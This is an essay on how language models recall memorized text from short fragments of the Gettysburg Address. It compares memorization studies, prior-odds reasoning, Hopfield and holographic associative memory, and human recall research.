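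Another reason is that few training examples start at "fought". People who quote the speech tend to start at "Four score" or "government of the people", so when a model encountered "fought" in this sentence during training, "the unfinished work which they who" nearly always came before it.

Phrase structure could also matter in itself. If a model finds the source by combining the words of a phrase into a single representation, a fragment made of two broken phrases would contain no complete phrase to combine.

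Finally, the problem could lie in how a chat model replies. "Long endure. We are" looks like a message sent too early, and ChatGPT responded by asking for the rest. It may have been able to identify the speech but treated the prompt as a mistake. In that case, syntax would affect the reply without affecting the model's memory. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* avoids this problem by testing only models that continue a text, because its method is poorly suited to chatbots.

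| Explanation | When a fragment should be hard | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | When its words are few and common | Lengthen the fragment but keep both ends inside phrases |
| Few training examples start there | When people rarely begin a quotation at that word | Match fragments for length and wording, and vary how often quotations start with them |
| Phrase structure | When it cuts across phrases, however long or unusual it is | Match fragments for everything except phrase boundaries |
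| Chat training | When it looks like an unfinished message | Use a model without chat training, or ask for the source without mentioning a speech |

The explanations overlap, since people usually start a quotation at a phrase boundary. Moving a five-word window through the speech one word at a time could separate them: "the unfinished work which they", then "unfinished work which they who", and so on. If phrase structure matters, recognition should rise and fall as the window meets phrase boundaries. If information matters, recognition should depend on whether the window contains an unusual word such as "unfinished".

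### Starting from an arbitrary point

A similar moving window has already been applied to whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* starts a new prompt every ten characters, so most prompts begin partway through a word. Each prompt is 50 tokens long, and the paper measures how likely the model is to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. For Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, 91 percent of the first Harry Potter novel falls within at least one continuation with a probability of 1 percent or more. The method also detected part of Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, quoted in another book, in a model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books.

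An awkward starting point therefore doesn't prevent recall when the prompt is long enough. But each character falls within about twenty overlapping continuations, and one success is enough to count the character as recalled. Many of the successes could come from prompts that happen to begin at the start of a sentence. Sorting the existing results by where each prompt begins would show whether they do.

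These prompts are also about twelve times as long as "fought here have thus". When the same researchers varied prompt length from 25 to 800 tokens, longer prompts revealed more memorized text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports the same pattern in three models for prompts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. It also found that placing other text before the prompt noticeably changed the probability of the memorized continuation for short prompts, but changed it much less for long ones. This fits Benzon's result, since a cue should matter most when the fragment is short, but even the 32-token prompts are far longer than any of his boundary-crossing fragments.

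### Recall that depends on the opening

Other models have much more trouble with prompts from the middle of a text. For *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2 percent of the training data came from old books on Project Gutenberg, and the rest from educational web pages. Each book extract had 8,192 tokens, which filled the context window, the longest text the model can process at once. They put the extracts into groups of 500 and showed the model each group a fixed number of times, from 1 to 128.

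They then gave the model part of an extract and compared its continuation with the real one. The offset is the number of tokens they skipped at the start of the extract before taking the prompt. They measured recall with Rouge-L:

Rouge-L = length of the longest sequence of tokens that both continuations contain in the same order / length of the real continuation

The shared tokens don't have to be adjacent, so even unrelated passages score about 0.18.

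With an offset of zero and only the first 50 tokens as a prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model perfectly reproduced the next 8,000 tokens for 248 of 500 extracts that it had seen 128 times. The 3-billion-parameter model did this for three extracts. Longer prompts reduced recall in the two smaller models and made little difference in the largest.

Recall fell sharply when the prompt started even 64 or 128 tokens into the extract. Longer prompts helped, but never enough to match prompts that started at the beginning, and the largest model did no better than the middle one. In one example, the smallest model continued an extract almost perfectly from its first 500 tokens. When the 500-token prompt started 128 tokens into the extract, the model got only the first few tokens of the continuation right. When it started 2,048 tokens in, the model produced a series of sentences about who "were the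 first to" do something.

Every extract began with a special token marking the start of a document, which might have triggered the recall. To check, Xu and colleagues retrained the smallest model so that it could not attend to that token. Recall at an offset of zero hardly changed, so the opening words alone were enough to trigger it. Recall improved slightly at an offset of 50 but still fell as the offset grew.

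The researchers also tried to use this weakness to prevent memorization. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated extract with passages from other books that varied from one repetition to the next, and left the rest of the extract unchanged. The prompt was then the first 500 tokens of the unchanged part. After 128 repetitions, the results were:

| Model and training text | Rouge-L | Perplexity of the real continuation |
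|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, normal extracts | 0.744 | 1.05 |
| 1 billion parameters, openings replaced | 0.181 | 16.0 |
| 8 billion parameters, normal extracts | 0.965 | 1.01 |
| 8 billion parameters, openings replaced | 0.181 | 3.6 |

With the openings replaced, neither model's continuation was any closer to the original than an unrelated passage would be. But the larger model had still learned a lot about the text from repetition. Its perplexity on the real continuation fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128. Given all the correct preceding words, it therefore assigned the next token a typical probability of about 28 percent, up from about 1 percent.

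### The start of a window and the start of a sentence

These results don't clearly support Benzon's view, even though his sentence openings did best, because an offset measures distance from the start of the training extract, whatever the syntax. A broken phrase has an offset of zero if it starts the extract, and a sentence that begins 2,000 tokens in has a large offset.

Three of Benzon's fragments come from the same sentence, which makes it possible to compare their positions in the speech:

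- "It is for us the living" comes after 163 words.
- "To be dedicated here to the unfinished work" comes after 170 words.
- "Fought here have thus" comes after 181 words.

Without a cue, ChatGPT identified the speech from "It is for us the living" and "to be dedicated here to the unfinished work", but not from "fought here have thus". Distance from the opening can't explain the difference, but the number of training texts that start at each point could, because "It is for us the living" is a natural place to begin a quotation.

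The Gettysburg Address also appears less uniformly in training data than the extracts in this experiment did. Each extract began at the same place in the context window every time. On the web, the speech appears after titles, introductions and other speeches, and many pages quote only part of it. A model trained on these varied pages may depend less on the opening words.

The technical report on Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, offers some support for this. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the models on Gutenberg extracts placed in the training data. Among the 5 percent that the models recalled best, recall varied slightly with the offset but did not drop sharply. The high-scoring extracts all came from canonical works that also appear in many versions elsewhere in the training data, including the Bible, Shakespeare's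 plays and the US Constitution.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest instead that recall stayed steady because their training method leaves some tokens out of the loss, which prevents long chains of dependence on the opening. Both explanations could be right. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because only 22 of 10,672 extracts had a Rouge-L of 0.7 or more. The top 5 percent could include several hundred extracts, most of which the models recalled poorly at every offset.

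The same report mentions a further problem for fragments typed alone, which is that a word can have a different token when a space comes before it. In Lincoln's sentence, "fought" follows a space, but at the start of Benzon's prompt it probably did not, so the first of about four tokens may have differed from the one in the speech. "A new nation, conceived in Liberty" has the same problem, but more of its tokens still match those in the speech.

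### Finding the middle by starting at the beginning

ChatGPT was worse at locating Benzon's fragment in the speech than at identifying the speech. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem with GPT-2 Large, a small, older model. They trained it to memorize Wikipedia paragraphs, each with an identifier such as the article's title. Given the title, it could recite the whole paragraph word for word 85 percent of the time.

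The model did much worse when it was asked for one numbered sentence from a paragraph. It answered correctly 34.5 percent of the time, and most of its correct answers were first sentences. When the request was instead for the "first", "second" or "last" sentence, its accuracy was 97.5, 5 and 0 percent respectively. Training it to recite the whole paragraph before giving the numbered sentence raised its accuracy to 98.5 percent. Reciting the paragraph first also helped two larger models, raising accuracy from 22.5 to 100 percent in Qwen1.5-4B and from 17 to 95.5 percent in Llama2-7B.

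ChatGPT seems to have used the same method for "fought here have thus". It quoted the speech from "Four score" and stopped after the ninth of its ten sentences, which contains the fragment. People rarely stop one sentence short of the end when quoting the speech, so the fragment probably influenced where the quotation ended. Once ChatGPT had written that sentence, it could compare the words with the fragment in its context. For "long endure. We are", it started with the closing lines. That fragment comes near the beginning of the speech, so ChatGPT could not have reached it by continuing forward.

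A sentence's number is a different kind of clue from its words. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a sentence and the paragraph's identifier, it produced the next sentence correctly 81 percent of the time and the previous sentence 18.5 percent of the time. A model can therefore continue a memorized text from the middle if the prompt contains the words at that point. Benzon's fragments contain such words, but far fewer, and he gave no title.

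Training models to use later text does not remove this preference for earlier text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) studies models that learn to fill a gap from the text on both sides. It split 100 tokens of context between the two sides and found that recall of the missing passage improved steadily as more of the tokens came before the gap. Recall dropped sharply when little or no text came before it.

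Varying where the training examples start does help. Zhu and colleagues made new copies of each paragraph, each starting with a different sentence, and the model could produce any numbered sentence with 100 percent accuracy. The same number of unchanged copies lowered accuracy to 23.5 percent. The researchers note that the model still reads its memory in order and that the new copies only give it more places to start.

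Something similar may explain why ChatGPT so often gave the closing lines. People quote "government of the people, by the people, for the people" on its own, so many training texts start quoting the speech near its end. The opening and closing lines would then be the easiest places for the model to start quoting, whatever fragment the user typed. A researcher could test this on a model with public training data by counting how many quotations in the data start at each word of the speech and comparing the counts with where the model's own quotations start.

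Models also recall facts better when they come from the beginning of a document. *Where is the answer?* (2024) trained models on documents and asked questions about different parts of them. With the best training method it tested, accuracy was 60.1 percent for the first part and between 21 and 27 percent for each later part. But answering these questions doesn't require the document's exact words, so the cause may be different.

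### The cue as a change in the odds

A cue could make up for a weak fragment by raising the odds before the fragment (the prior odds), without changing how the model processes the fragment. As in the earlier calculation about Slonski's signal, the fragment multiplies the prior odds to give the odds after it (the posterior odds).

Suppose, as an invented example, that "fought here have thus" is 10,000 times as likely to appear if the source is the Gettysburg Address as if it is not. With no cue, the user could be typing almost anything, so the prior odds of the speech might be 1 to 1,000,000. The posterior odds are then 0.01, a probability of about 1 percent. If a cue narrows the possibilities to twenty equally likely speeches, the prior odds become 1 to 19 and the posterior odds about 526, a probability of 99.8 percent.

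The fragment provides the same evidence in both cases, but the answer changes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. So Benzon's abrupt change from failure to success doesn't require a region with a sharp edge or a cue that makes a broken phrase easier to process.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a related account of language models in general, in which a model has degrees of belief in hidden concepts. Text in the prompt changes those beliefs according to how well each concept predicts that text. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, changes the concepts' prior probabilities directly. The researchers tested the account in five sets of experiments on a model's persona, none of which involved memorized texts.

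On this view, Benzon's cue and the fragment are separate pieces of evidence. The same arithmetic applies to both, with the odds after reading the cue serving as the prior odds for the fragment. If the cue shifts the odds, a model should need fewer words to recognize the speech when it has the cue. A researcher could test this by lengthening "fought here have thus" one word at a time, with and without the cue, and plotting how often the model names the source. The two curves should have the same shape, with the cued curve rising earlier. If the model's difficulty is that it can't enter the speech at "fought", the cue should do little to help it continue from there, even when it names the source correctly.

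### The answer may not depend on the fragment

A harder objection to the idea that the cue and the fragment work together is that ChatGPT might name the Gettysburg Address for any fragment, because it is such an obvious example of a very well-known speech. Benzon used no control fragments to test this. In the example's terms, the cue might make the prior odds 3 to 1 in favour of the speech, while the fragment makes no difference. ChatGPT would then give the right answer 75 percent of the time.

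Benzon's three successes can hardly distinguish these accounts. If the cue and the fragment combine as in the earlier example, the probability of three correct answers out of three is about 99 percent. If the fragment contributes nothing, the probability is still 42 percent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), or 73 percent with prior odds of 9 to 1.

The fact that one quotation ended in the right place doesn't settle this either. ChatGPT could have chosen the Gettysburg Address from the cue alone, recited it from the beginning, and stopped when it reached words that matched the fragment. The fragment would then have helped ChatGPT find the place in the speech but not identify the speech. ChatGPT's hesitant wording in that reply fits such a guess.

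The two accounts make different predictions about fragments from other speeches. Suppose a researcher gives the model four common words from the middle of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and describes them as "a fragment from a very well-known speech". If the model uses the fragment, it should name the Gettysburg Address less often than when it is given only the cue, and if it ignores the fragment, it should name the address just as often. The second result would suggest that the cue never helped ChatGPT place Benzon's fragments.

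## Recall as the completion of a pattern

If the cue and the fragment did work together in Benzon's exchanges, ChatGPT behaved like an associative memory, a system in which part of a stored pattern retrieves the whole. Such a system can retrieve a pattern from something that only resembles it, whereas a library catalogue requires the reader to know the right heading.

Benzon proposed the idea in *Notes on ChatGPT's "memory" for strings and for events* because it is how he would describe a person who produced a whole speech from its first six words. He uses human memory only as a starting point and doesn't claim that a language model works like a mind. He puts the boundary-crossing fragments in the same class as his prompt "Johnstown flood, 1889", arguing that both are more or less arbitrary phrases linked to something larger, the fragments to a text and the prompt to an event. He offers no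 model of how this happens, but he suggests two papers to begin with, both from a tradition that compares memory to a hologram.

### Many patterns in one store

A hologram is a photographic record of interfering light waves. Light from the whole scene reaches every part of the plate, so a broken piece can still reproduce the scene, though less sharply. In the 1960s this made the hologram an attractive model for a memory that spreads each item over many cells. Gabor (1968), in *Holographic Model of Temporal Recall*, credited Longuet-Higgins with a mathematical counterpart of the hologram for events in time, and proposed another model that he considered a closer match. Longuet-Higgins, Willshaw and Buneman (1970), in *Theories of associative recall*, observed that most of the well-developed models had "a certain family resemblance".

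Two equations describe much of this family. To link each pattern a_i with a partner b_i, where both are lists of numbers, the memory adds all the pairs together in one table:

M = Σ_i b_i a_iᵀ

To recall something, it multiplies the table by a cue c:

M c = Σ_i (a_i · c) b_i

The product a_i · c measures how well the cue matches pattern i. The memory returns a sum of all the partners, each weighted by its match. If each pattern is its own partner, a cue that resembles part of one pattern retrieves that whole pattern, mixed with weaker traces of the others.

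The second paper on Benzon's list, by Michael Jones and Douglas Mewhort (2007), applies the idea to language. According to the abstract that Benzon quotes, their model learns the meaning and order of words using two operations, convolution and superposition. Convolution combines two lists into a third of the same length:

(a ⊛ b)_k = Σ_j a_j b_{k−j}

Positions wrap around at the end of the list. Superposition is simply addition. Here is an invented example with four numbers per word, in which "thus" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and "nobly" is (0, 0, 1, 0):

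| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| "far" | 5, 2, 7, 1 |
| "advanced" | 1, 0, 0, 3 |
| "thus" convolved with "far" | 1, 5, 2, 7 |
| "nobly" convolved with "advanced" | 0, 3, 1, 0 |
| The memory, which is the sum of the two rows above | 1, 8, 3, 7 |
| What "thus" retrieves | 8, 3, 7, 1 |

Convolving with "thus" moves the other word's numbers one place to the right, and retrieving with "thus" moves the memory's numbers one place back. The result is "far" plus some noise from the other pair, but it is still much closer to "far" than to "advanced", so a system that picks the nearest known word gets the right answer. With long lists of random numbers, the noise partly cancels out. Convolution gives the same result in either order (a ⊛ b = b ⊛ a), so a model that has to store which word came first also needs to treat the two positions differently.

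In a memory like this, no part of the store is reserved for one speech. All four numbers in (1, 8, 3, 7) contain something of "thus far", and the middle two also contain something of "nobly advanced". So on a holographic account, Benzon's region would be among the cues or the states they retrieve, not where the words are stored.

The weakness of the two equations is that they return a blend. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) had already argued that other devices could improve on the hologram. One is a grid of switches. Storing a pair turns on every switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. During recall, an output line activates only if enough of its switches receive a signal, and this threshold removes the weak traces.

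### Settling into a basin

Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, also use a threshold, but apply it again and again. As *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) sets out, the state q is a list of +1s and −1s, the table W is a sum over the stored patterns like the one above, and each update is

q_new = sign(W q)

The network repeats this until the state stops changing. Each stopping point is a fixed point, ideally one of the stored patterns. The updates lower a quantity called the energy,

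E(q) = −½ qᵀ W q,

so people often compare the state to a marble rolling to the bottom of the nearest hollow.

The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of all starting states from which the updates lead to it. This gives "region" an exact meaning. A researcher can test whether a state belongs to the basin for the Gettysburg Address by running the updates and checking whether they end there, without having to choose a cut-off, as they would with the overlapping clouds that Shafran and colleagues fitted.

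A classic Hopfield network has a small capacity. With 4,000 units it can hold about 550 random patterns if it tolerates small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, describe a version whose capacity for random patterns grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Its state ξ can be any list of numbers, and its energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + constant,

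where x_i is stored pattern i. The update that lowers this energy is

ξ_new = Σ_i p_i x_i, with p_i = exp(β x_i · ξ) / Σ_j exp(β x_j · ξ).

As in the holographic models, the result is a weighted sum of everything in the store, but the exponential exaggerates small advantages in the match. The inverse temperature, β, controls how much it exaggerates them.

Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if every state that starts within some sphere around it converges to the same fixed point, and the spheres for different patterns don't overlap. Each sphere therefore lies within that fixed point's basin. When a pattern is well separated from the others, a single update usually takes the state almost all the way to the fixed point.

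The network also has fixed points that hold no single pattern. If several patterns resemble one another and little else, the state can settle near their average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. Its basin would match the reading of Benzon's phrase as a genre region, and the basin of a single pattern would match the reading as a text region. Even if the network starts from one of the similar patterns, it drifts to the average, so a network that had merged all famous speeches in this way could not return Lincoln's. A recitation state has no counterpart here, since a Hopfield network only retrieves.

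### Ten texts and one cue

Suppose that a network has stored ten texts about war, of which only one is a well-known speech, and that "fought here have thus" matches each of them at 0.5. Every text then gets a weight of 0.1, and the network returns an even blend. Now suppose that Benzon's cue raises the match for the speech to 0.8 and leaves the others alone. With β = 10, the weight of the speech is

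e^(10 × 0.8) / (e^(10 × 0.8) + 9e^(10 × 0.5)) = e³ / (e³ + 9) ≈ 0.69.

The holographic equations would have raised its share only from 10 to 15 percent (0.8 out of a total of 5.3). The result depends heavily on β, and the weight would be 0.13 at β = 1 and 0.999 at β = 30. A second update at β = 10 raises the weight from 0.69 to about 0.99 if the stored patterns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

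This looks like good support for associative memory, since a vague cue turns a tie into a clear answer. But the same numbers come out of the prior-odds account, in which the cue makes some sources more likely before the fragment counts for anything. Let f be the list of numbers for the fragment and c the list for the cue, and let the network's starting state be their sum. Then

weight of text i ∝ exp(β x_i · c) × exp(β x_i · f)

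probability of text i ∝ P(text i | cue) × P(fragment | text i)

Both lines multiply a factor for the cue by a factor for the fragment. In the example, the cue multiplies the odds of the speech by e³, or about 20, which raises them from 1:9 to 20:9. The probability of the speech is then 0.69, whether the calculation is described as retrieving a pattern or updating a prior.

No set of replies from ChatGPT could show whether it was settling into a basin or only reweighting its options, at least for a single update. Repeated updates make a network that settles more certain than the evidence warrants, but a system with a stronger prior would be just as certain, and nobody knows what prior ChatGPT gives to the Gettysburg Address. The difference would have to show in the activations. In a network that settles, states that start in the same basin move closer together as the updates continue, and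 the effect of a small change to the state dies away. A system that only reweights its options doesn't have to do either.

### One step of attention

The modern Hopfield network attracted interest mainly because Ramsauer and colleagues showed that its update has the same form as attention in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An attention head computes

softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

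The queries (the rows of Q) correspond to the state, the keys (the rows of K) to the stored patterns, and 1/√d to β, where d is the length of each key. V holds what the head passes on. This match is far too limited to show that a transformer is an associative memory with a basin for every text it has learned.

In a language model, the stored patterns are the keys, which come from the tokens of the prompt. When the model processes "fought here have thus", attention at "thus" can draw only on those four tokens, not on a stored copy of Lincoln's speech. The match could help explain how ChatGPT compared a fragment with a quotation it had already written, but not how the model got the quotation out of its weights. Ramsauer and colleagues also propose a layer that learns its stored patterns during training. This is closer to what Benzon's idea requires, but they offer it as a new component for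 building networks.

The match also covers only one update. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) equates one update with one attention layer that has a single head and identity projection matrices, meaning that the layer uses the states directly instead of first transforming them into queries, keys and values. Real models have many heads and learn those transformations. A Hopfield network also repeats the same update until the state stops changing. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing the state, and includes a block of neurons that the formula leaves out, so several dozen layers in a row need not reach a stable state.

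A more recent paper, *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025), instead derives self-attention as the adiabatic limit of a more general Hopfield network, then drops that approximation to build a new attention layer. This is a way to improve transformers, but it does not establish whether existing ones have basins of attraction.

Even if the match were perfect, a speech couldn't be a fixed point, because a fixed point is a state that doesn't change and a model's state has to change with every word it recites. At most, the speech could be a path through activation space that nearby states move toward, which is close to Benzon's older picture of a memory as a series of states that evolve out of one another.

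Some evidence counts against a wide basin around such a path. Chen and colleagues found that models recovered from added noise less well on memorized texts than on others, whereas a basin should improve recovery. Janiak and colleagues reported stable regions that resemble basins, but the edges of these regions seem to follow the predicted next token rather than the text. Neither experiment tested states from different prompts for one famous text, so a narrow basin for the Gettysburg Address is still possible.

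### How people recall a text they know by heart

Benzon looked at human memory because of a court case in Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), which he quotes at length in *Notes on ChatGPT's "memory" for strings and for events*. In an abbreviated record of a Swazi trial, a magistrate asks a woman how she received a blow to the head. She starts at daybreak and lists the people she met and what they said. He interrupts twice, and each time she answers that she hasn't got there yet and continues her account, until she reaches the blow. Benzon comments that it is as though she could enter the memory only at the beginning. He adds that when he loses his place in a tune he plays by ear, he may have to start again.

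The court record is weaker evidence than the tune. The woman's answers suggest that she knew which event the magistrate meant and when it happened that day, so she may have been following a custom for giving accounts. Bartlett himself believed, based on what colonial administrators reported, that the habit was common in societies with little schooling. She was also recalling events in her own words, while ChatGPT was quoting a text.

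For *Very long-term memory for prose and verse* (1977), the psychologist David Rubin asked undergraduates to recall five passages they had learned while growing up in the United States. They remembered only parts of the passages, but they remembered those parts word for word, and Rubin found no sign that they filled the gaps with plausible words. They recalled the beginnings best. Prompts such as first letters, music and function words (like "the" and "of") helped them recall more and reduced the advantage of the beginning. Their recall tended to start and stop where a speaker would pause for breath.

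That last finding is the closest human parallel to Benzon's distinction between fragments. Pauses usually fall between phrases, so a fragment like "fought here have thus" would begin and end inside the pieces in which people seem to store a text. ChatGPT's quotations in reply to the three cued fragments also start and stop at pauses, at "Four score", "that this nation, under God" and "so nobly advanced". A model could learn this just by training on pages where people quote the speech from one pause to another. Rubin measured where recall begins and ends, but did not test whether a fragment that spans a pause is a bad cue.

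Rubin explained his results by chaining, in which each unit of the text retrieves the next. In a Hopfield network, by contrast, any sufficiently large part retrieves the whole at once. In a later chapter on rhymes and ballads, *Oral Traditions as Collective Memories*, Rubin (2009) argues that people who know such a piece can't say in any detail what happens in the middle without going through it from the start. They need a "running start" because the words, rhythm and melody so far all help to cue the next word. In computing terms, he says, the memory is not "content addressable", whereas an associative memory is supposed to be. ChatGPT did something similar when it recited nine sentences of the speech to reach "fought here have thus".

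The same chapter describes a parallel in human memory to combining the fragment and the cue. Asked for a building material, or for a word that rhymes with "eel", people seldom come up with "steel". Asked for a building material that rhymes with "eel", they nearly always do. Rubin reports that such pairs of cues succeed far more often than the strength of each cue alone would suggest. The arithmetic of the ten texts gives the same result. If twenty building materials and twenty rhymes come to mind equally easily, each cue alone gives "steel" one chance in twenty, but "steel" is the only word on both lists, so the two cues together identify it. Two weak hints can therefore work together in people, as they seemed to in ChatGPT, and explaining this doesn't require a region for "steel".

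Knowledge of a genre can also supply words, sometimes the wrong ones. In one experiment Rubin describes, 27 undergraduates heard a ballad about a train wreck ten times, with 24 words changed so that they no longer rhymed or alliterated with their neighbours. Students who heard the original version recalled 51 percent of the original words, but those who heard the altered version recalled 24 percent of the replacements. Nobody who heard "telling Steve" remembered it correctly, and two people changed it to "saying Steve", the original wording, which they had never heard. This is a kind of pattern completion that draws on the pattern of ballads in general. Recall of the passages in the 1977 study showed no such effect, perhaps because the students had learned those passages word for word over many years.

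### Where the comparison with people fails

People who recite can use tune, rhythm, images and the movements of their hands as cues. Rubin notes that ballad singers often have to play or hum a stanza before they can recall its words. A language model working on text has only tokens, and it represents rhyme and rhythm only as far as these helped it predict words. If people depend on a running start because it supplies those other cues, a model's preference for beginnings must have a different cause, such as how often quotations in its training data start at the beginning of a text.

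Models also depend less than reciters on starting from the beginning. Given 50 tokens from the middle of a well-memorized book, a large model can often continue word for word, and ChatGPT named the Gettysburg Address from "a new nation, conceived in Liberty" without the words that precede it. But when ChatGPT quoted from the speech, it favoured the closing lines, whereas Rubin's students did best on the openings.

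The most useful comparison would be to test people who know the speech by heart on Benzon's twelve fragments, with and without the cue, and on fragments of other speeches. No one seems to have done this. If people also failed on "fought here have thus" and then succeeded after the cue, that would show that the pattern of answers doesn't depend on anything peculiar to transformers.
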